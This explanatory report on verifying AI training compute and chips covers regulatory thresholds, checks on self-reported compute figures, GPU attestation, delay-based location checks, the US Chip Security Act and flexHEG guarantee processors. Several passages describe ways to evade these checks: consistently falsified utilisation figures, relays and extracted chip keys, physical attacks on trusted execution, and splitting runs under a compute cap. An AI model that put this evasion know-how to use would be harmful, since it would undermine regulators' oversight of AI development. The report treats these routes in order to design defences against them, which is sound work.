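The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in US Executive Order 14110 applied from October 2023 to January 2025. The 4,000 chips in the example would need about two years to reach the threshold at 40 per cent utilisation. The order also required companies to report computing clusters with fast internal networks and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. That speed equals about 100,000 H100s, 25 times as many as in the example. At the same utilisation, such a cluster could pass 10^26 operations in 29 days.

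California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Developers below the threshold must still document their training compute, training time and energy use, and provide this information on request. The Commission could therefore ask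 for the figures behind the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendments to the Act did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

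Their workload depends on where the threshold is set. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 to focus on the most advanced models. France and Germany have also pushed for an increase (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an increase, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

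How accurate a count has to be also depends on where the threshold is set. The European Commission allows an error of 30 per cent either way if developers document their method and assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the present threshold. If the threshold were 10^26, the same error would not put this developer over it.

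### Checking a reported figure from outside

Ansari finds that EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The simplest check is to ask for both counts and compare them, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Twice the example's figure would be 1.26 × 10^25, so a model above the EU threshold could be reported as below it without the discrepancy looking suspicious.

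A developer could avoid any discrepancy by falsifying its figures consistently. Suppose the developer trained its model on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, by running 4,000 chips for 60 days at about 51 per cent utilisation. It declares 15 trillion tokens and 30 per cent utilisation. Both methods then give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and both false numbers are within the normal range. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the developer's own figures cannot detect this kind of fraud.

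If the developer rented the chips, the cloud provider could supply independent evidence. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and on what kind of network, for billing. Here, those records would confirm the 4,000 chips and 60 days, which are true, but the provider would also need data on the chips' activity to expose the false utilisation figure. Many large developers own their clusters or work closely with the provider. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission may have no power to demand the records. A developer could also spread the training over several providers.

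Verifiers would benefit most from a way to predict how fast a given model should run on given hardware. If they knew that a model should reach 50 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, they could ask why the developer claimed only 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Measurements from the hardware could narrow the range. *FLOP around and find out* estimated training compute from GPUs' power draw, memory traffic and communication with other GPUs. The author calibrated the method on sample training runs with 88 different settings. On runs new to the estimator, half the estimates were within 10.4 per cent of the true count. The author then altered the workloads to mislead the estimator, as a cheating developer might. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. An error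 that large would make the run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 6.2 × 10^24, almost exactly what the developer in the example declared. The median errors are still much smaller than the threefold range that comes from knowing only the chips and dates.

Outsiders without access to the hardware have to rely on published information. When a developer does not report its compute, Epoch AI estimates it from details of the hardware or by counting operations. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from a model's test scores, since models trained with more compute generally perform better. A model that did unusually well for its reported compute would raise further questions. But the jump in scores from GPT-4o to o1 shows that a high score can have other causes, so this method is better for choosing whom to investigate than for proving that a report is false.

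The measurement standards people hoped for in 2020 only partly exist. Developers now have formulas and lists of what to include. But the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, and the Commission lets developers choose their own method within its 30 per cent margin. Erben and colleagues conclude that no standard method yet covers different model designs and kinds of training.

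Brundage and colleagues asked for a laboratory to account for one project in great detail, and Meta's report on Llama 3 came fairly close. Erben and colleagues cite its sections on infrastructure and training as an example of what developers should give regulators, but note that it lacks a specific timeline and full information about the training data. Without these, an outsider can't fully check the count of either processing power or training compute.

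## Can a chip prove what it is and what software it runs?

Software on a server can report any chip model its owner likes, so a verifier needs evidence that the owner can't simply make up. Digital signatures can provide it. A private key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't feasibly work out the private key. Attestation relies on a private key that exists only inside one chip, so a valid signature from that key must come from that chip.

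### From the factory to the signed report

Suppose a verifier wants to check one of the 4,000 H100s in the running example. Nvidia burned a private key into that chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software on the chip or the server ever has access to this key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

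*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes the later steps for the H100, which Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) worked out from patents, talks, driver code and their own experiments. Whenever the chip starts, it first runs a small program that nobody can change, which checks the next piece of firmware, the chip's built-in control software. The chip also takes "measurements", which are hashes of its firmware and security settings. It derives a second private key from some of these measurements for signing reports, and certifies that key with the burned-in one.

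A feature called secure boot prevents the chip from running firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature. But Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware may be out of date or have known flaws, and that someone with access to the server can change the security settings. The verifier therefore still needs a report of what the chip has loaded. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation depends on keeping a private key secret. Anyone who extracted the private key could forge reports.

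To request a report, the verifier sends a new random number, which the chip includes in what it signs. Without this number, the owner could save a valid report, change the software and present the old report later. An H100's report identifies the firmware and driver versions and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware.

The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the chip's signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the signature on the report and compares the hashes with the approved values that Nvidia publishes for those versions. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

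### Trusted execution environments

The H100's report covers the chip's firmware and settings, but not the program that trains the model. That program starts on the server's ordinary processor, which sends work to the GPU, so the verifier needs a second report from the processor. Each layer of software can hash the next layer before starting it, creating a record that can extend from the processor's firmware up to the training program.

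Recent Intel and AMD server processors can produce such a report for a trusted execution environment that holds a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operating system doesn't have. The server's administrator can still switch the virtual machine off.

The industry calls this protection confidential computing, and Nvidia has extended it to GPUs. Data is encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU. Inside the GPU it is unencrypted, but a hardware firewall blocks outside access to most of the memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the designers left out encryption there because they considered it highly impractical to open the chip's package and probe the memory. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and send the decryption key only after both reports pass, so the company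 that runs the server never sees the weights.

### Nvidia's chips from Hopper to Rubin

When Brundage and colleagues asked for such features in 2020, they existed only on ordinary processors. Nvidia notes that its GPUs had checked their own firmware since the Volta generation, but they could not attest to it. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential computing, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. It reached the market in late 2022, and the software to use these features followed in July 2023. In November 2024, attestation was still "effectively just Hopper", according to a reply to the Nvidia developer forum question *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*

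Hopper's protection suits small jobs better than large training runs. A protected virtual machine can use one GPU or all eight in a server, but traffic between the eight GPUs is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links as well (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). For Rubin, the generation after that, Nvidia advertises a single protected domain covering a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. A cluster of 4,000 chips would need 500 domains with Blackwell and 56 with Rubin.

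Encryption takes time, and estimates of how much vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) both report tests of inference on Hopper chips. For Blackwell chips, Nvidia has published its own test of the B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the firm Confidential.ai, reports tests of both inference and training on a server with eight B200s.

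| Test | Chip | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper | Inference, most typical queries | Under 7 per cent |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Inference, two models | 17.7 and 21.1 per cent |
| Nvidia | B300 | Inference, one large model | 1.0 to 7.5 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, well-tuned software | 1 to 3 per cent |
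| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training, 8-bit numbers | 24 per cent |

Asad and Grunseid find that the GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before and that the delays arise where data enters or leaves a chip. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated model that needed 181 commands per output step, each step took 2.4 times as long when the software sent the commands one at a time, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them into one. Software settings may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the inference tests.

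Training is slower mainly because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and better software can't remove the delay from encrypting that traffic. A 13 per cent slowdown would stretch the 46-day run in the example to 52 days and add more than $1 million at the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier. The slowdown for 4,000 chips could be greater. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data takes a slower route through the processors.

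### What a valid report leaves open

If both reports pass, the verifier knows that a genuine chip of a stated model, with approved firmware and settings, is working with a processor that loaded a particular set of programs. In the example, this is good evidence that the chips exist and are H100s, but much weaker evidence for the developer's other claims.

Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Reports from day 1 and day 46 describe only the chip's state at those two moments. In between, the owner could have left the chip idle or restarted it without the protections. The training program's hash is also the same whichever model it trains, because the model and data are inputs to the program.

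The verifier would have a history only if the approved program kept one. The program could record the hash of the weights and the amount of computation at regular intervals, and sign each entry with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. The verifier could trust the log as much as it trusted the program. Ruiloba Portilla lists signed "workload certificates" of this kind among the proposals for verifying AI agreements, but notes that they face unsolved technical problems.

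Valid reports also don't show that a developer has declared all its chips. A developer with 5,000 chips could submit reports from only 4,000. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for recent network cards and for the switches that connect GPUs. This would help a verifier check that the declared network equipment is genuine and runs approved firmware, but a developer could leave out equipment here too. A standard report doesn't show where a chip is, although location checks can build on the same signature.

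A valid report from an H100 doesn't show that the accompanying telemetry, such as readings of power draw, temperature and utilisation, is true. The records in the report cover firmware and settings, while the owner usually collects telemetry with its own software and could alter it before passing it on. In full confidential mode, Nvidia also disables the GPU's detailed performance counters, because they could let an outsider infer what the chip is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the remaining management channels give only basic information about the card's health. A verifier may therefore lack the measurements needed to estimate training compute.

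### Verifiability as a security property of data centres

Data-centre operators already pay for locks, guards and encryption to keep intruders out. Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that they should treat verifiability as a security property too. Verifiability here means an operator's or user's ability to make claims about a data centre's configuration and operation that outsiders can check.

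Aarne describes today's attestation features as a patchwork. He proposes extending them to the whole data centre and combining them with physical security that outsiders can check, such as tamper-evident cameras and access controls. A developer could then prove claims about a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. Governments might eventually use the same system to confirm that a model runs with agreed safeguards. He adds that policymakers can't require any of this until precise technical standards exist.

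There is a commercial case for this kind of proof even without an international agreement. Ruiloba Portilla, whose report Aarne supervised, points out that business customers currently have no cryptographic assurance that a provider is running the model it promised. With such proof, foreign customers would need to rely less on an American cloud company's word that their data is safe, and importers of US chips could show that they were using the chips as stated.

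Some of this demand already exists. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple is extending this system, which handles AI tasks too demanding for a phone, to Google's data centres. Nvidia supplies Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing for the project. VentureBeat reports that 75 per cent of organisations surveyed by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 per cent were using it in production.

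But commercial demand won't produce everything a regulator needs. These products mainly protect a customer from the company that runs the servers. A developer that rented chips could use the same protection to hide its work from the cloud provider, which would then have less to tell a regulator. The regulator benefits only if the developer also agrees to run software that the regulator has approved. Commercial customers may pay for the keys, certificates and encryption, but governments would probably have to negotiate the agreement on software.

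### Trust in the manufacturer

Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the approved hashes and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. Anyone who controlled its signing keys could certify a fake chip or approve firmware that reported false hashes. Much of the system is also secret. Gu and colleagues could examine only one open-source component, and they found that Nvidia named one processor on the chip as the source of the report in its patents and a different one in a talk.

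The risk that a chipmaker will forge reports depends on who is checking whom. A US agency that checks Nvidia chips in Malaysia has little reason to fear that Nvidia will forge reports for the buyer. But Chinese inspectors would have reason to doubt Nvidia's signatures, just as American inspectors would have reason to doubt Huawei's.

Supporters can reply that attestation is still useful to customers, domestic regulators and export authorities, who can accept the manufacturer's word. For rival states, Ruiloba Portilla lists methods that work outside the chip, such as using devices to copy network traffic and rerunning computations on hardware the verifier trusts. These methods don't rely on the manufacturer's signature, so they could expose a false report.

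### Physical access

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported in September 2026 that researchers with physical access to servers had broken the protections of Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. Both companies acknowledged the findings but said their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. Nvidia's white paper likewise puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and the company's confidential GPUs depend on an Intel or AMD processor for part of the evidence.

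This limit may be acceptable to a cloud customer, since a large provider that tampered with its own servers would risk its business. It is much more serious when the prover is a hostile state that owns the building. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that nobody can patch a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a successful attack could remain useful as long as the chips are in use.

Aarne proposes combining attestation with physical security, and tamper-proof enclosures could add to this. Each chip also has its own key, so stealing one key would let the prover forge reports only for that chip. Forging reports for all 4,000 chips this way would take 4,000 thefts, and the cameras might record any of them. This defence would fail if the prover found a flaw that let it forge reports without extracting each chip's key.

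## Can a chip prove where it is?

An H100 gives the same signed report in China as in Malaysia. Its location matters to export authorities because US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China and smugglers have found ways around them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000.

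Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling differ enormously. US prosecutors filed charges in March 2026 over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving along Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant. An authority that could check chips' locations directly would rely less on customs records and court cases.

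GPS is poorly suited to proving where a chip is, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals measure communication delay instead.

### Distance from delay

The verifier sets up a "landmark server" at a known place. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. When the signature arrives, the server stops the clock and checks that it came from the right chip. The chip's distance d from the server can then be no more than

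d ≤ v × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The formula divides by two because the signal goes there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 2,000 km.

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment holds data in queues, and the chip takes time to sign. If queues and signing used up 5 of the 20 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 1,500 km away, but the verifier can't tell how the time was spent and still has to allow for 2,000 km. Such delays can only make the limit too generous. An owner can make a chip seem further away by slowing its reply, but can't make it seem closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close. Because a slow reply may only mean a poor connection,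 the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals in air cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a prover with a long chain of radio masts could in theory reply in 20 milliseconds from 3,000 km away. A cautious verifier would assume the higher speed.

Singapore is just under 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 20 milliseconds, the chip could just possibly be in Hainan. A reply after 10 milliseconds rules this out even at the higher speed, because the chip must be within 1,500 km.

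### Using several servers

Each server's timing places the chip inside a circle on the map, so with two servers the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose two servers 2,500 km apart each receive a reply after 15 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 1,500 km of each. The overlap is a narrow area between the servers, about 500 km wide and 1,660 km long, with 8 per cent of the area of either circle. A third server, off to one side, could shorten the overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, describes systems with a dozen or more servers spread over a wide area.

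For export controls, the verifier usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. Even that is difficult to establish near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to sign, that alone would add 500 km to the maximum distance the verifier could infer. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time, but a cheat who found a faster way to sign could then make the chip seem closer than it was.

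*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that delay-based checks are the most promising approach. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a higher estimate from the same institute, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Renting existing servers could be cheaper, and a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud.

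### Relays, stolen keys and silence

A smuggler couldn't hide a chip's location by having an ordinary computer near the landmark server forward each challenge to the chip in China, because the signal would still have to travel to China and back. To reply quickly enough, the nearby computer would have to sign the challenge itself, which requires the chip's private key.

Like attestation, the method therefore depends on keeping that key secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

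A boxed chip can't reply to a delay check. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, since investigations have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. The authority would learn of a diversion only when chips that should have been running failed to reply.

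A chip can also fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a delay in opening its data centre. IAPS recommends combining delay checks with a central register of chips, so the authority knows which ones to expect. If 3,600 of the 4,000 chips in the running example replied, an inspector could look for the other 400 by serial number.

### Inspections, video tours and sworn statements

Avellar compares delay checks with site visits and video inspections. Owners could also sign a sworn statement that their chips are where they should be.

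| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High, because it needs trained staff | Covers only the day of the visit |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Lower than a visit | The owner can stage it or use AI-generated video |
| Sworn statement | Little for the authority, but the owner has to count its chips | Depends on the owner's honesty |
| Delay check | Fairly low | Doesn't work while a chip is off, and relies on a secret key |

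In September 2026 CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, concluded that delay checks were also the cheapest option, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Infobae. The magazine considers them the hardest to evade as well. An honest sworn statement requires somebody to keep track of every chip, which may explain why this option is not the cheapest, even though the statement itself costs almost nothing to write.

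Site visits are still necessary when something looks wrong. Avellar suggests using delay checks routinely and following up on anomalies with a video tour or a visit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has too few staff to visit every site. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doesn't expect this to fix the shortage. Exporters or independent auditors could do more of the checking, although the US has no system for accrediting such auditors.

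Another weakness of checks by the seller is that the seller profits from the sales. Nvidia's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's count may be accurate, but a regulator would want some way to check it.

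### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has developed its own tool for reporting chips' locations. As described in December 2025, it was to be an optional software update that estimated location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

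The tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) presents it mainly as a way to keep large numbers of GPUs running well. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power draw and memory errors to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The service can also check the chips' attestation reports. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that others can audit it.

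Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official Nvidia partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would also require "neocloud" providers outside the US (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that its staff would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

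That is about as many GPUs as one cluster at the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number also doesn't show how well the tool detects diversion. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how audits would establish location. The method matters because the owner could easily falsify a location the agent inferred from the server's internet address, but not a signed reply timed by an outside server. TecnoAndroid lists cryptographic attestation as a feature of the tool for Blackwell and Rubin chips but not for Hopper chips such as the H100.

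The requirement affects only companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A smuggler's customer in China has no reason to install the agent. The tool can still help expose the company that resold the chips, because an auditor would see that the reseller had bought 4,000 GPUs but could account for only 3,000.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers high-performance chips already subject to export controls. Exporters would have to report any credible evidence that these chips had been diverted or tampered with.

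The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision of the bill, allows regular site audits as an alternative to delay checks. Under certain conditions, it also accepts certification by US-headquartered companies that all their chips are accounted for. Bill Huizenga, the lead sponsor in the House, drafted an amendment in 2025 that would have added the Act to the annual defence bill, but the Act was still in committee the following spring.

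The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the federal government about $12 million by 2031. An amendment dated 28 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for an assessment of which mechanisms would be feasible and what they would cost.

By November the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.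 As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the Act was not law. Its chances look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for either "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department writes rules that accept regular stocktaking, a chipmaker may therefore not need delay checks.

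Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the required technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts it interviewed agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had assured him Nvidia could comply, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what they said. But Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it harder to argue that locating chips is infeasible, at least in the data centres of cooperative customers.

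The timetable is more open to dispute. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply, and critics say major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters reply that recent chips already contain the necessary key, so a firmware update would be enough. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that this could take as little as six months.

### The dispute over back doors

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as back doors, hidden ways for the US to get into secure systems. Nvidia denies this and also says its chips contain no kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely.

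A delay check needs neither. The chip signs a random number, and the server learns roughly how far away the chip is but nothing about the data on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the clause it quotes, though, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (one that stops a chip working outside a set area). The clause doesn't prevent a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily.

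The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, argues that a location feature could create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Software that accepts outside messages gives attackers another target, and some sensitive data centres keep their machines off the internet.

Foreign buyers may object even if the feature is secure. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a legal mandate would give the impression that US government control over the technology is growing. Some buyers might switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Transformer considers Huawei's chips far behind in quality and scale. Foster's next proposal could add to their suspicion, because it would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before they connect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could make it easier for other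 buyers to comply with export controls.

### Remote users and unknown workloads

The Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not switch it off, so the chip could keep training models in China while they investigated the company that resold it.

A chip can also be in the right place but used by the wrong customer. Suppose the 4,000 H100s are in a Malaysian data centre and respond to a nearby server within 2 milliseconds every day. A Chinese company could rent all of them over the internet, train a model and download the weights without moving any chips. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard. The Commerce Department's November rule on identifying end users directly addresses this problem. A bill to give the department clear legal authority over remote access passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate,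 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

Finding out who uses the chips requires other evidence. Avellar recommends that exporters search company records for hidden owners and check that a buyer's stated purpose fits its usual business. For example, an exporter would have reason to question a games studio that ordered 4,000 H100s. Cloud providers could check their customers' stated purposes in the same way. But Avellar notes that ownership checks can only screen buyers before export, not monitor them continuously, so a buyer that passed could later rent its chips to someone else.

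Location checks also don't reveal what the chips compute. The 4,000 chips would send the same replies whether they were training the declared model, training a different one or sitting idle. The replies show the minimum number of chips in the area but, like attestation reports, they can't reveal chips the owner left out.

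## What could verification hardware built into or around the chip do?

Location checks and attestation reports don't show what a chip goes on to compute, so several proposals would add hardware that records or restricts the chip's work while it runs. The most detailed of these hardware-enabled mechanisms is the flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research funding agency ARIA.

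The design adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and can access the data and instructions going in and out. The enclosure holds both the chip and the processor. The processor has its own clock and private key. It can check the chip's work against a rule, sign the result and, if someone with the authority has configured it to, block the chip.

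The verdict can be as short as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP", so the developer needn't reveal the model or the exact figure. The rules are software, which authorised parties can update. A rule might require a safety test at regular intervals during training, or keep a powerful model encrypted so that only approved flexHEG devices can run it. But no device can determine whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses intends to fix or exploit them.

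### Enforcing a cap on training compute

Suppose that an agreement caps every training run at 10^25 FLOP, and that the 4,000 H100s in the running example have guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how the processors could keep a joint count:

1. The owner switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
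2. Each processor counts its own chip's operations, using the chip's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power draw.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its processor attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to the data, with the count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
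5. When the finished weights leave the cluster, a processor adds up the list and signs a certificate.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A's record shows 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the list for all 4,000 chips would fill only about 120 kilobytes.

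At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would reach the cap after 72 days. If the processors only verify, the developer could continue past the cap but would not get a certificate of compliance. If they also enforce the rule, they would block any operation that would take the run over the cap. Either way, the verifier would no longer have to rely on the developer's utilisation figure.

A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, saving the weights and feeding them, disguised as training data, into a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect outside data and approve its hash, or the processors could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some time. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions,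 could enter immediately, but the processors would log the amount.

It would be harder to stop a developer from training several specialised models, each under the cap, and combining them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model trained with the same total compute. They suggest that regulators watch for many similar runs happening at the same time.

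The count is also accurate only if the measurements in step 2 are. To check them, the guarantee processor could recompute a random portion of the chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, though a slower processor might be enough. Some rules, such as a ban on a certain training method, would require a record of every operation, not just a total. They roughly estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of records per second, or about 160 terabytes across all chips for the 46-day run in the example. They consider automatic checking of such records the most valuable research goal, but think it needs a lot of work.

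### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne compare several places for the guarantee processor:

| Place | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control processors already on the AI chip | Direct access to the chip's state, and hard to tamper with | Secret designs that outsiders can't easily audit |
| High-bandwidth memory | Direct access to the weights | Needs memory with built-in processors, which manufacturers are still developing |
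| Network card | Sits on the path between servers, and other companies can make a replacement | Has to carry a great deal of traffic without slowing it down |
| Server management module | Easy to replace | Off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
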